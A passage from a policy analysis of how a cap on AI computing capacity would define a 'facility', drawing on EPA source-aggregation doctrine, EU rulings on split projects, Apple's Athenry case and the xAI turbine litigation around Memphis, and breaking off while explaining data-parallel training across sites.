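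EPA's argument about fairness applies here too. If Abilene were one facility with a cap of 1 GW of IT power, Oracle's 824 MW would leave Microsoft 176 MW, enough for about half of one of its two buildings. Oracle could also be liable if Microsoft switched on too many chips in halls that Oracle can't enter. A cap could solve the liability problem by giving each owner a fixed share of the site's allowance and penalizing only the owner that exceeded its share. But Microsoft would still lose most of its planned capacity because Oracle got there first.

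A group of legally separate companies can get around the narrow reading. For example, if the cap is 100,000 H100e per facility, an AI developer that wants three neighboring halls with 90,000 each could have a different company own each hall.

- If three subsidiaries of the developer own one hall each, the test still works. A parent can command its subsidiaries, so there is one facility with 270,000 H100e, which is over the cap.
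- If three unrelated investment funds own the halls and rent them to the developer, the leases decide the result. Leases that let the developer choose the chips give it control of all three halls.
- If the leases leave that choice to the funds, there are three legal facilities. The developer can simply refuse to rent a hall that doesn't have the chips it wants, and then use all 270,000 H100e for one training run.

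Under the Meadowbrook letter, the developer's bargaining power in the last case would probably count as influence, not control. EPA's older reading might have counted it as control, because each fund depends on a single customer. But that reading could also treat any landlord and its main tenant as under common control, even if the landlord has no part in a scheme.

The arrangement would not look suspicious, either, because Crusoe and its partners already used outside investors, joint ventures and long leases to help pay for Abilene. The Meadowbrook letter warns companies not to use the new reading to "artificially separate" one source into several, but it doesn't explain how to tell an artificial separation from an ordinary business deal.

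### Affiliates, tenants and users

One reply is an affiliate rule, which treats companies as one if they have enough ownership in common. Such a rule is easy to apply, but the result depends heavily on the ownership threshold. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI. If the cap grouped halls by user and treated a stake of 25% or more as affiliation, all ten buildings at Abilene would be one facility. With a threshold of 50%, there would be two. The higher threshold seems more sensible here, since O'Brien reports that the two companies are increasingly pursuing AI separately. But it would let a company hold a 49% stake in each of several neighboring halls without the halls counting as one.

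No ownership threshold would catch the three unrelated funds, because the developer doesn't need to own any part of them. To catch them, a cap needs a rule about use, such as counting neighboring halls together if one company, including its affiliates, has the right to use more than half the capacity of each. The developer in the example would then have one facility with 270,000 H100e, whoever owned the chips. Oracle's and Microsoft's halls would stay separate unless one company rented both.

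The rule would need a minimum period, perhaps a month, so that a customer renting chips for an afternoon didn't change the site boundary. It would also need a way to handle a developer that kept its share of one hall at 49% to stay under the threshold. Counting the capacity each company has the right to use, with no threshold for each hall, would avoid that problem but require more detailed records.

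A regulator can apply these rules only if it knows who the tenants are, which is hard to establish from outside and can change quickly. After OpenAI withdrew from the Abilene expansion, Nvidia and Meta were both reportedly interested in it before Microsoft arrived.

A list of tenants from the landowner would not be enough. Crusoe's direct customer is Oracle, and OpenAI is Oracle's customer, according to Baxtel's *Crusoe*. Crusoe might not know how Oracle divides its capacity among customers, and Lancium might know less. Each company would have to report its customers, down to the company that runs the computing jobs. They could file these reports confidentially, since the regulator needs the names and quantities but the public doesn't need the prices.

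If Microsoft rented its finished Abilene halls to OpenAI, a count by user would rise from 1.02 million to 2.5 million H100e on the day the lease began. A regulator that learned of the lease only afterwards would have to order a running data center to shut down some of its capacity. If such leases needed approval before taking effect, the regulator could refuse one while the halls were still legally separate.

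## When is a later phase part of the same facility?

Crusoe is building Abilene in stages, and Virginia DEQ says that data center developers "routinely" do this. Financing, grid power and tenants often arrive at different times, and a company that waits can fill its later halls with newer chips.

A company can exceed a per-facility cap by building in phases if the regulator checks only the size of each new application. Suppose the cap is 1 GW and the company applies for 200 MW at a time. The regulator will approve every application, and the sixth will bring the campus to 1.2 GW.

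### A limit on the total or on each project

A cap avoids most of this problem if it limits the total capacity inside the boundary at any one time. Then, once the regulator has settled the boundary, it doesn't matter when the company built each hall or whether it planned them together.

A standing total in H100-equivalents also counts growth that involves no construction. Microsoft's newer chips at Abilene will provide about 1.8 times the computing capacity per megawatt of Oracle's, so a company that made a similar upgrade in an existing hall could nearly double the hall's capacity without a building permit or more power.

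The alternative is a rule that applies to each new project, as air permitting and environmental assessment rules often do. A compute cap could end up working this way if it exempted existing halls or if officials enforced it only through building permits. The regulator would then have to decide which phases make up one project.

### When does EPA treat two changes as one project?

When a major source of air pollution makes a change, EPA's rules require a full review only if two conditions are met. The project itself must significantly increase emissions, and the whole source must show a significant net increase once officials include other changes over a five-year period.

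A project that stays under the first threshold never reaches the second check, which gives companies a reason to split projects. If the threshold were 40 tons a year, two changes that each added 30 tons would avoid review. As a single project, they would add 60 tons and go on to the second check.

EPA combines changes that are separate only in name, a policy it calls project aggregation. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2009) sets out the current policy. In 2006, the agency had proposed combining changes that depended on each other to be technically or economically viable. Many commenters found its definitions too rigid, and EPA gave up on a precise rule.

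The 2009 policy treats changes as one project if they are "substantially related". Changes may be related because they have an apparent technical or economic connection, or because one could operate alone but would lose much of its benefit without the other. In EPA's example of a car factory, expanding the paint line and installing a bigger oven to handle the extra output count as one project. If the factory instead expands the paint line and upgrades a boiler to drive a pump elsewhere in the plant, those are probably two projects, even if the boiler also heats air for the paint line.

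Joint planning, close timing and connected equipment all suggest a substantial relationship, but none proves it. A common business purpose isn't enough. A 1993 EPA memo about a 3M research site suggested that a plant's "overall basic purpose" could link its projects, but the 2009 policy rejects this because almost any two investments support a company's goal of making a profit.

Timing alone can't justify combining two changes, but it can count against combining them. EPA does not presume that simultaneous changes are related, because plants often save unrelated jobs for a scheduled shutdown. It presumes that changes three or more years apart are not substantially related, since they usually belong to different planning and funding cycles. Evidence can overturn this presumption, and EPA gives the example of a phased plan with economically related upgrades in 2009 and 2013. Some commenters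 wanted an absolute cutoff, but EPA refused because companies often carry out large projects in phases over several years.

EPA measures the three years between permit approvals, or between construction starts if there are no permits. But elsewhere the policy refers to an earlier change that has *operated* for three years. The difference would matter for a data hall that took 18 months to build, because three years after its approval it would have operated for only 18 months. A cap with a time limit has to specify one starting point.

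The policy took nearly ten years to come into force. EPA suspended it in February 2009 after an environmental group objected, proposed to revoke it in 2010, and revived it in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018). The policy is not a binding rule, and states with approved permit programs can define a project differently. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* (2025) reports that EPA's page for data center developers links to both documents.

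Under a compute cap, this test could separate phases on the same campus. Two halls that a company plans together and connects to train one model would be substantially related. If the halls instead had separate power and cooling and were rented to different customers, they might share little besides the business of selling computing capacity, which would not be enough to combine them.

### Virginia's five-year period

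Virginia sets a longer period for data centers. In its permit program for smaller pollution sources, the state can add together construction phases within five years of each other. Its program for major sources has no time limit. Virginia DEQ therefore advises data centers not to exceed the major-source threshold, 100 tons a year in most of Northern Virginia, "at any stage of development".

A developer that follows this advice has to treat the threshold almost as a limit on total emissions across all phases, and estimate the last phase's emissions before applying for a permit for the first. The National Law Review's *What Data Center Developers Need to Know* (2025) similarly tells developers to model emissions over the whole period in which they expect to build.

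Gibson Dunn explains that a developer whose plant could exceed the major-source threshold can also avoid the stricter review by accepting an enforceable permit that keeps the plant's potential emissions below that threshold. A compute cap could use the same method, letting a campus with equipment for 1.5 GW operate under a permit for 1 GW as long as the regulator could read its meters.

Separate applications are weak evidence that a company is trying to evade a threshold. Virginia's approvals lapse if a company doesn't start building within 18 months or stops for 18 months, so a developer that expects long gaps between phases has an ordinary reason to apply for each phase separately.

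### European rulings on split projects

European Union law requires an environmental assessment before a government approves a project that is likely to have significant environmental effects. For many types of project, governments can set a size threshold below which no assessment is needed. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered how such thresholds apply when a project is split into parts.

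Ireland required an assessment for new forests of more than 70 hectares. To prevent splitting, it also counted adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. The court found that several developers could still plant next to each other without an assessment if each stayed under 70 hectares over three years.

Ireland's threshold for requiring an assessment of peat extraction was 50 hectares. Work at Clonfinane Bog began in 1994 without an assessment because the area was smaller. By the time someone asked in 1996 whether the project needed one, it had grown past 50 hectares. Ireland did not dispute that none of its peat projects had ever been assessed.

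Ireland argued that the European Commission had to prove that developers were actually abusing the thresholds. The court disagreed because the flaw was in the wording of the Irish rules. It held that Ireland had exceeded its discretion by setting thresholds without making sure that developers could not defeat the law's purpose by splitting projects.

Two later cases applied the principle to infrastructure:

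- **Madrid's ring road.** The city divided work on the road into 15 projects, only one of which exceeded the regional threshold of 5 km. The CJEU's *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008) told the Spanish court to check whether it had to treat the projects together because of their proximity, similarities and interactions.
- **A power line between Austria and Italy.** About 7.4 km of the line was in Austria and 41 km in Italy, and the threshold was 15 km. Austrian officials had counted only their own section. The CJEU's *Umweltanwalt von Kärnten v Kärntner Landesregierung* (2009) held that Austria had to require an assessment because the whole line exceeded the threshold.

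The Irish ruling covers more than deliberate splitting. Digging up bogs does the same damage whether one company or ten unrelated ones do it, so the court was concerned with the combined effect. A compute cap meant to help inspectors could likewise count unrelated owners' halls together. For a limit on training runs, the "interactions" that the court mentioned in the Madrid case would be a better test.

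These rulings can require a government to assess a project, but they don't limit its size. Madrid could still rebuild its whole ring road after an assessment.

### Apple's one hall out of eight

The question of phases arose in Ireland after Apple applied in April 2015 to build one data hall near Athenry, County Galway. Its masterplan showed that it might eventually build eight on the 202-hectare site, and the company applied separately for a substation large enough to supply all eight.

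Ireland's planning appeals board asked Apple to describe the likely effects of the first hall and of the later phases. The board approved the hall and the substation in August 2016. Two local residents challenged the approvals, and the main question was whether the board should have assessed the whole masterplan first.

The High Court rejected the challenge in 2017. According to Irish Legal News' *Court rejects application brought against proposed Apple data centre in Athenry*, the judge thought it would have been wrong for the board to speculate about future contingencies. The residents appealed, and in April 2019 the Supreme Court of Ireland's *Fitzpatrick v an Bord Pleanála* (2019) made three findings:

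1. The board did not have to carry out a full assessment of the masterplan. Its duty was to assess the developments for which Apple had requested permission.
2. In doing so, it had to take account of possible later phases "as far as practically possible".
3. It had met that duty by adopting its inspector's reports.

The Irish Times' *Supreme Court dismisses residents’ appeal over Apple’s Athenry data centre* reports that the inspector considered the potential effects of seven more halls significant. He left their detailed assessment to future applications, under the energy policies in force at that time. Apple had already abandoned the project, but the court heard the appeal because its ruling would affect other data centers.

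The decision doesn't contradict the European rulings, because Apple had not used phases to avoid an assessment. The board assessed the first hall and would have had to consider any application for another. The dispute was over how much the board had to study in advance.

An assessment can "take account of" uncertain plans without giving them a precise weight, but a cap is a numerical limit, so the planned halls either count toward it or don't. The Athenry approach is still useful as a disclosure rule. If a company has to reveal its later phases at the start, the regulator can warn the company that they will exceed the cap, before it pays for a substation to supply them.

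### Six phases under a 1 GW cap

Suppose a company adds 200 MW of facility power to a campus every 18 months, and the cap is 1 GW (1,000 MW) per facility. For simplicity, each phase receives approval and starts running on the same day. A regulator could count the phases in at least three ways:

- **A five-year window** adds up the phases approved in the last five years, including the new one.
- **A masterplan test** adds up every phase in the company's current plan, whether or not the company has built it.
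- **A standing total** adds up everything on the campus, including the new phase.

The table shows the megawatts counted at each application. It gives two versions of the masterplan test, one for a company that submits a single plan for all six phases and one for a company that submits two plans of three phases each.

| Phase | Year | Five-year window | One masterplan | Two masterplans | Standing total |
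|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 1,200: over | 600 | 200 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 400 | 1,200: over | 600 | 400 |
| 3 | 3 | 600 | 1,200: over | 600 | 600 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 800 | 1,200: over | 600 | 800 |
| 5 | 6 | 800 | 1,200: over | 600 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 800 | 1,200: over | 600 | 1,200: over |

Under the five-year window, this company can keep adding phases indefinitely. From the fifth phase on, an old phase drops out of the count whenever a new one enters, so the count stays at 800 MW. After 15 years the campus would have eleven phases totaling 2,200 MW and would still comply with the cap.

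A window limits how fast a campus grows but not how big it gets. If the company added 200 MW every six months, roughly the pace of Oracle's Abilene campus, it would reach 1,000 MW after two years, and the regulator would refuse the sixth phase six months later. But the company could build that phase once the first was more than five years old. EPA's three-year presumption would be even weaker for the original campus. Without evidence of a common plan, only neighboring phases would be close enough in time to avoid the presumption, and each pair totals just 400 MW.

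Drafters could try to repair the five-year window by linking phases in a chain, so that each phase joins any other within five years of it. All six phases would then count together, and the regulator would refuse the last one. But the company could break the chain by waiting a little over five years after the fifth phase, and its compute count would then restart from zero.

The masterplan test can work much earlier than the others. If the company submits a single plan for 1,200 MW, the regulator can refuse the first application, seven and a half years before the campus would exceed the cap. The company would have to cut its plan to five phases. But it could also avoid the test by submitting two smaller plans or by not writing down its later phases. A regulator could look for other evidence of a larger plan, such as Apple's substation for eight halls, but it would then have to judge each case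 separately again.

Plans also change. If planned halls counted against a site's allowance, the eight halls Apple planned at Athenry would have counted even though Apple built none of them. Where several companies on a campus share one allowance, a developer could keep a rival out with a plan it never intended to carry out.

The standing total stops the company at the sixth phase, no matter how it words its plans or how long it waits. Its main drawback is that the refusal comes late, when the company may already have bought equipment and signed a tenant. A cap could combine a standing total with a duty to disclose future phases and to get approval before building each one. Disclosed phases would not use up allowance until the regulator approved them.

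### Buying the land next door

Even a standing total depends on the boundary, which can move when a company buys land. Suppose the company has finished five phases, is exactly at the 1,000 MW limit, and buys a neighboring property in year 7.

If the land is empty and the company builds its sixth hall there, the properties touch and have the same owner, so a test based on contiguous land and common control would treat them as one 1,200 MW facility, which is over the cap. But if the law fixed the boundary at the property lines in the first permit, the new hall would be a separate facility. Using the old property lines makes it harder for a company to split its campus by selling a strip of land, but it would also let a company avoid the cap by expanding onto land it buys later. The law should therefore keep land inside the boundary after a sale and add land that the company buys later.

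The purchase could also include a running data hall. If the neighbor's hall uses 300 MW, the buyer's total rises to 1,300 MW on the day of the sale, although nobody has built anything. A rule that applies only to new construction would miss this. The five-year window would also miss it, because it would count 600 MW from the buyer's last three phases and at most 300 MW from the neighbor's hall. The masterplan test would miss it unless the buyer had included the hall in its plan.

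Buying empty land can put a company over the limit if the land connects two campuses. Suppose the company also owns a 400 MW campus half a mile away, which is far enough to be a separate facility under Virginia's distance bands. If it buys all the land in between, the two campuses become one contiguous property with 1,400 MW. The company could avoid this by leaving a gap or, if the cap had no affiliate rule, by having an affiliate buy the land.

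The National Law Review advises Virginia developers to consider, in their real estate contracts, whether a property transfer could lead the state to review adjacency again. Under a compute cap, the regulator should review such purchases before they close, as it would a lease that merges two facilities, while it can still make the buyer reduce capacity or sell a hall.

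## Does a shared power plant join sites together?

A company can also connect two properties by running a power line between them, without buying the land in between. For example, a gas plant in Mississippi powers a data center about a mile away in Tennessee, at the southern edge of Memphis. The plant has no AI chips, so it adds no computing capacity, but it could still matter to a compute cap if two data halls that share it count as one facility.

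### xAI's sites around Memphis

xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, has two data centers in Memphis and plans a third across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX, another Musk company, bought xAI in February 2026. The addresses and most of the dates below come from the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), a letter in which the civil rights organization warned xAI of a lawsuit. The computing figures are Epoch AI's.

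| Site | Address | Size | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road, southwest Memphis | 276,000 H100e | xAI announced it in June 2024 |
| Colossus 2 | Tulane Road, Whitehaven, Memphis | 1,246 MW of IT power, 1,475,000 H100e | xAI bought the property in March 2025, and Musk announced in January 2026 that the site was running |
| Gas plant | 2875 Stanton Road South, Southaven | 495 MW from the first 27 turbines, with a permanent plant of 1.2 GW under construction | An xAI subsidiary bought the land in July 2025 |
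| Colossus 3 (planned) | 2400 Stateline Road West, Southaven | Musk said it would bring xAI's total to "almost 2GW" | xAI announced it in December 2025 |

The NAACP's letter gives Colossus 2's street number as 5400 in one place and 5420 in another. A regulator that matched records by address could mistake the one site for two.

Colossus 3 would stand just south of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 is farther away, but the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) puts it less than ten miles from the gas plant. Colossus 1 has its own permitted turbines and also uses power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility.

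xAI operates through affiliates, so the land records don't show one company called xAI. MZX Tech, a Wyoming company, owns the gas plant and its land, and another affiliate, CTC Property, applied for the turbine permit at Colossus 1. xAI wholly owns MZX Tech, and SpaceX owns xAI, so an affiliate rule would treat them as one company. The NAACP also found a more direct link between xAI and MZX Tech. Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, was authorized to sign MZX Tech's air permit documents and dealt with the state about the turbines.

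### Three turbines become 69

xAI needed power for Colossus 2 before it could get a permit for a permanent plant. It began bringing in gas turbines on trailers on 1 August 2025, starting with three. There were 18 by the end of October, 27 by the end of the year, and 33 by mid-April 2026. Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, reported 46 in May and 69 by the end of July.

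None of the turbines had an air permit. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality had told xAI that they would be exempt if they were "mobile", meaning that each one stayed on its trailer, and "temporary", meaning that xAI intended to keep each one in place for less than 12 months.

Both conditions apply to one turbine at a time, so the exemption set no limit on the total. The department told Mississippi Today in May 2026 that xAI didn't have to notify it when adding turbines. When the newspaper asked whether their number was limited, the department said it was "evaluating the situation".

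The number of turbines matters because air law treats this kind of plant in Southaven as a major source if it could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year. According to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the first 27 turbines could emit 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and 33 could emit 2,508 tons. The six turbines that xAI added therefore account for about 129 tons each, so any one of them would be well under the threshold alone, even though the whole plant could emit about ten times the threshold.

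A permit would also have forced xAI to install better pollution controls. In March 2026 Mississippi gave MZX Tech a permit for the permanent plant, which will have different turbines. The NAACP's brief puts that plant's emissions at almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. This is about a quarter of what the first 27 temporary turbines could emit, although the permanent plant will have more than twice their generating capacity.

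### Are turbines on trailers a stationary source?

The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court on 14 April 2026. They argue that the companies needed a state permit to build any stationary source of pollution, and a stricter federal permit because the plant is a major source.

The main dispute is whether the turbines are stationary. If they are, grouping them is straightforward under the three-part test for a single source, because they stand on one property, have one owner and do the same work. Mississippi requires the first permit even for small stationary sources, so stationary turbines would need it whether or not they were grouped.

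Mississippi's rules exempt "mobile sources" without defining them, so the NAACP relies on federal definitions:

1. A mobile source is a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine.
2. The turbines aren't vehicles, because they don't propel themselves or carry anything.
3. An engine doesn't count as a nonroad engine if it is subject to EPA's emission standards for new stationary equipment.
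4. Those standards cover gas turbines above a certain size, and all of these turbines are larger than that.

EPA's standards also define a turbine as stationary if it doesn't move while it works, even if it is mounted on a vehicle "for portability". The turbines' size and installation suggest that they are stationary. The smaller turbines are almost 100 feet long and weigh more than 200,000 pounds. They stand on concrete pads, and pipes and cables connect them to a gas supply and to Colossus 2.

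The NAACP argues that the law contains no exemption for temporary sources. It warns that a company could keep replacing its turbines and receive "perpetual exemptions on an installment plan".

That warning applies to a compute cap too. Suppose a law exempts any server container that is on a trailer and stays at a site for less than a year. A company could park 100 containers with 2,000 H100e each on one lot and replace each one after 11 months. The lot would always have 200,000 H100e, none of which would count toward the cap. A cap should count every chip inside the boundary on a given day, whether it is in a building or on a trailer.

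### The federal government tries to end the case

EPA repeated its view of portable turbines in a rule published in January 2026. But in June, the Justice Department asked the court to let the United States join the NAACP's case and to dismiss it. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* reports that a Pentagon declaration accompanied the request. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, later backed the request, according to Kanu and Wittenberg's *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (2026).

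Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the case but could not end it over the NAACP's objection. She did not decide whether xAI had broken the law, according to the Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the government then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it has the power to end the suit.

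On 30 October Judge Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She found that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). She accepted that Mississippi had told xAI otherwise but held that the state's view did not bind the court. The case can proceed, though the court has yet to decide on penalties or pollution controls.

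A July 2026 order from Mississippi set dates for xAI to retire the temporary turbines. The first had to stop in August, and most must stop by April 2027. The state let 13 of them run past their original 12-month limit, three by up to five months, because 41 permanent turbines were late. Rozier quotes xAI as saying it is "rapidly removing" the mobile turbines as it brings the permanent plant online.

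The case depends on a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private groups sue polluters. Without it, Mississippi's letter would probably have ended the dispute, since the state had accepted the exemption and the federal government did not want the case to continue. If only a regulator could enforce a compute cap, an exemption could go unchallenged in the same way, particularly where a government considers a site important to national security.

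### When does a power plant belong to the site it serves?

The NAACP didn't need to show that the gas plant and Colossus 2 were one source, because the plant was over the threshold by itself. The question matters more when a power plant and a data center are each under the threshold.

A power plant that exists to run a data center can count as part of the data center's industrial group, even though the industry codes in the three-part test put power generation and data processing in different groups. EPA dealt with this problem in 1980 through what is now called the support facility doctrine. Each source gets one code, based on its main product or service, and equipment that mostly supports that activity takes the same code.

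The doctrine satisfies only one of the three conditions, so the power plant and the data center must still be on contiguous or adjacent properties and under common control. At Memphis, common control is easy to show because xAI owns MZX Tech, but the distance between the properties is a problem. EPA might once have counted the power line toward adjacency, as it did the railroad between General Motors' plants in Lansing, but its current test excludes such links.

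EPA also explained how to treat a unit that supports two separate operations. In its example, a boiler supplies steam to a pulp mill and a plywood plant on the same site, both under common control. If the pulp mill uses most of the steam, the boiler's emissions count toward the mill, and the plywood plant remains a separate source.

The doctrine attaches a shared boiler to its main user but doesn't merge the users into one site. That works for pollution, because some site has to account for the boiler's emissions. The same rule would do nothing for a compute cap, because attaching a power plant to a data hall adds no chips to the hall's total. If drafters want shared power to join two halls, they have to write a separate rule.

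### San Antonio's four permits

Separate ownership is a bigger obstacle in the threatened lawsuit over two data center campuses in San Antonio. Vantage is the developer, and VoltaGrid supplies each campus with power from a separate gas plant. In a July 2026 notice, environmental and consumer groups count four minor-source permits for the gas plants and backup diesel generators, and allege that the projects needed major-source permits.

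The grouping could determine whether the sources are major or minor. Suppose the threshold for a major source is 100 tons a year, each gas plant could emit 90 tons, and the diesel generators on each campus could emit 60. Counted separately, the two plants and two campuses are four minor sources. Counting each plant with the campus it serves gives two major sources of 150 tons each.

The support facility doctrine helps the groups on the question of industry codes, because a gas plant built to power a campus can take the campus's code. The gas plants would also have to be close enough to the campuses to count as adjacent. But Vantage and VoltaGrid are separate companies, and the doctrine doesn't put them under common control.

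Under the test in EPA's Meadowbrook letter, dependence on a supply contract is not enough to show control. A contract that let Vantage decide when VoltaGrid's generators ran, or which pollution controls they had, would be much better evidence than one that only set a price for electricity. Texas could take a broader view, since the letter isn't binding.

Developers can therefore split a project fairly simply by hiring an independent power company. They may also have ordinary business reasons to do so, such as not wanting to run a power plant themselves. A compute cap can avoid the dispute by ignoring who owns the plant and using a test based on whether the same plant serves two halls, since a contract with an outside supplier doesn't change that.

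### Turbines are easier to see than cables

A shared power plant is useful evidence because outsiders can observe it from the air, which they can't do with buried network cables. The NAACP's lawyers counted the Southaven turbines in aerial and satellite photographs. Thermal images from 31 October 2025 showed that at least nine of the 18 turbines then on the site were running.

Gas turbines, substations and power lines also leave records. The NAACP obtained emails between xAI's consultant and the state that listed the turbine models and their arrival dates. A regulator could use such records to find sites that a company hadn't declared, or to check its declared power.

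Two halls can draw electricity from the same power plant without their chips working together. For example, a company could run a training job in one hall and rent the other to customers, with no data passing between the halls. Conversely, two halls with separate power plants could train one model over a fast network.

How strongly a shared power plant suggests that two data halls are one site depends on the purpose of the cap. For a cap on training runs, a shared plant is a reason to ask for the companies' network plans. For a cap meant to help inspectors, the shared plant is more directly useful as evidence, because inspectors can monitor both halls' electricity in one place.

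### How much computing can a power plant support?

The capacity of a power plant also limits how many chips can run at once. xAI's permanent plant will generate 1.2 GW. At Epoch AI's usual ratio for companies outside the big cloud providers, 1.2 GW of facility power leaves about 857 MW for computing equipment. The number of H100-equivalents that this could run depends on the hardware:

| Hardware similar to | H100e per MW of IT power | H100e on 857 MW |
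|---|---|---|
| Amazon's New Carlisle site | 790 | 680,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,180 | 1,010,000 |
| Microsoft's planned halls at Abilene | 2,200 | 1,890,000 |

The highest figure is almost three times the lowest, so a regulator would need to know which chips the site used, as well as the plant's capacity, to tell whether the site complied with a cap of one million H100e. The plant's capacity is much more informative for a cap in megawatts.

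Even then, the regulator has to add up every source of power, because measuring only the permanent gas plant would miss any grid supply. Colossus 2 already has an estimated 1,246 MW of IT power, so at the same ratio the whole site needs about 1,740 MW. The gas plant could supply only about two-thirds of that. In May 2025, the local utility said it had discussed up to 1.1 GW of grid power with xAI for the Tulane Road site, though xAI had not made a final request.

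A plant can also be larger than its data center needs, because the operator may keep spare turbines for breakdowns. Its capacity is then only an upper limit on the computing it can support. Meters at each hall would give a better estimate of how much is running.

### Everyone shares the grid

A shared power supply should not be enough on its own to join two sites. Colossus 1 uses power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also supplies other data centers across several states. If a shared supply were enough, all of these data centers would count as one facility, including those of rival companies that have never dealt with each other.

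A shared grid connection is a narrower test, but it can also group unrelated users. A developer may build one large substation and lease the halls behind it to several tenants, who would then have to share one compute allowance.

A better rule would count only a dedicated supply and only halls with the same owner or user. For example, a law could treat two halls as one facility if both of these are true:

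- One power plant or private substation supplies a substantial share of the power for each hall, perhaps 25%.
- One company, together with its affiliates, owns the chips in both halls or has the right to use most of their capacity.

Suppose a 900 MW gas plant supplies 500 MW to hall A and 400 MW to hall B, three miles away. The halls share one compute allowance if the same company uses both, but each has its own if rivals use them. It doesn't matter who runs the plant, so a company can't get its halls counted as separate sites by hiring an outside firm to run it.

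The company could still avoid the rule by giving each hall its own plant. This could be expensive with conventional power stations, because each would need its own spare capacity. But if the company used dozens of small turbines on trailers, it could split them into two groups and rewire them. Oracle's and Microsoft's campuses at Abilene already have separate gas plants, apparently for reasons unrelated to a cap.

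Shared power should be one way to show that two halls belong to the same facility, but it should not be a requirement. A regulator could presume that neighboring halls with a shared power plant and a common user are one facility unless the company proves otherwise.

### A site that crosses a border

The state line between Memphis and Southaven creates a problem that no distance rule can solve alone. Mississippi regulates the gas plant in Southaven, but the data center it powers is in Tennessee. Shelby County, Tennessee, issued the permit for the turbines at Colossus 1 but has no authority over those in Southaven. If each state inspected only its own side, neither inspection would cover both the chips and the plant that supplies most of their power.

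Colossus 3 would put chips on both sides of the Tennessee-Mississippi line. Suppose it has 400 MW of IT power, and both states have a cap of 1,500 MW per facility. Tennessee would count Colossus 2's 1,246 MW and Mississippi would count Colossus 3's 400 MW, so each would be under the cap. Together they have 1,646 MW, which would be 146 MW over the cap if the whole site were in one state. The company wouldn't need to widen a gap or sell any land to comply, because each state would count only the chips on its own side.

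A state could count the chips across the border when it decides whether a hall on its own side may operate, much as Austria had to count the Italian section of its cross-border power line. But the order of construction would matter. If the Tennessee halls were already running when the company applied to build in Mississippi, only Mississippi could refuse the new hall. Tennessee could only order cuts at halls it had already approved. If Mississippi had no cap, the company could keep expanding there while Tennessee tried to enforce its own.

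Tennessee would also need information from Mississippi about the chips in Southaven, since Tennessee's inspectors couldn't enter a hall there. The company might challenge such a rule in court, because the US Constitution limits how far states can regulate business outside their borders.

A federal cap would solve the problem at Memphis if one office decided where each site ended. If the federal government left that decision to the states, as it largely does with air permits, the two states could still count the halves separately. FERC avoided this problem in its ruling on Dalreed Solar's plants by applying one national rule and giving little weight to the county line between them.

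National borders pose the same problem without a higher authority to solve it. If two countries each capped facilities at 1 GW, a company could put 800 MW on each side of their border and run both halves as one 1.6 GW site. To prevent this, the countries would have to agree on a boundary test, exchange their counts and decide which of them could refuse the next hall.

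## Does dedicated fiber make distant sites one facility?

Two halls on opposite sides of a border can train one model only if their chips can exchange data quickly enough. Fiber-optic cable makes that possible across a whole country. Microsoft's linked sites in Wisconsin and Georgia are roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. That distance is about 70 times FERC's ten-mile limit for power plants. EPA once counted two General Motors plants as one source partly because a railroad ran between them. The drafters of a cap would have to decide whether a fiber cable should have the same effect.

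### From the rack to the long-distance link

A network link's bandwidth is the number of bits it can carry each second, and its delay is the time each bit takes to arrive. Over long distances, delay depends mostly on the length of the cable, because light in fiber takes about 5 microseconds (µs) per kilometer. Bandwidth depends on how many fibers and how much equipment a company pays for.

The bandwidths in this table come from Microsoft and from Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), an engineering post about the company's Ohio cluster. The distances are examples.

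| Layer | Bandwidth | Distance | Delay in the cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a rack of 72 GPUs (Microsoft) | 14.4 Tbit/s between GPUs | 2 m | 0.01 µs |
| Between racks at one site (Microsoft) | 0.8 Tbit/s between GPUs | 500 m | 2.5 µs |
| Between buildings in one region (Meta) | Typically 1/4.5 of what the network inside the buildings could send | 7 km | 35 µs |
| Between two regions (Meta) | 16,000–48,000 Tbit/s in total | 300 km | 1,500 µs |
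| Wisconsin to Atlanta (Microsoft) | Not public | 1,130 km | 5,650 µs |

Inside a rack, GPUs split single calculations and exchange partial results many times during each training step. These exchanges are very sensitive to delay, and Microsoft gave its Fairwater buildings two stories partly to shorten the cables between racks. Each GPU has less bandwidth between buildings, so engineers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside a building and use the links beyond it for exchanges that happen once per step or less.

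Delay hardly affects those less frequent exchanges. If a training step takes 10 seconds, a signal gets from Wisconsin to Atlanta in less than a thousandth of that time. Cables follow longer routes than a straight line, but even 4,800 km of fiber adds only 24 ms. Over a few kilometers, switching equipment can add as much delay as the fiber. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* allows 28 µs for this equipment at each site, the same delay as 5.6 km of fiber.

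### How much data do two sites exchange?

The simplest way to train one model at two sites is called data parallelism. Each step works like this:

1. Each site has a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data.
2. Each site calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes, to do better on that share.
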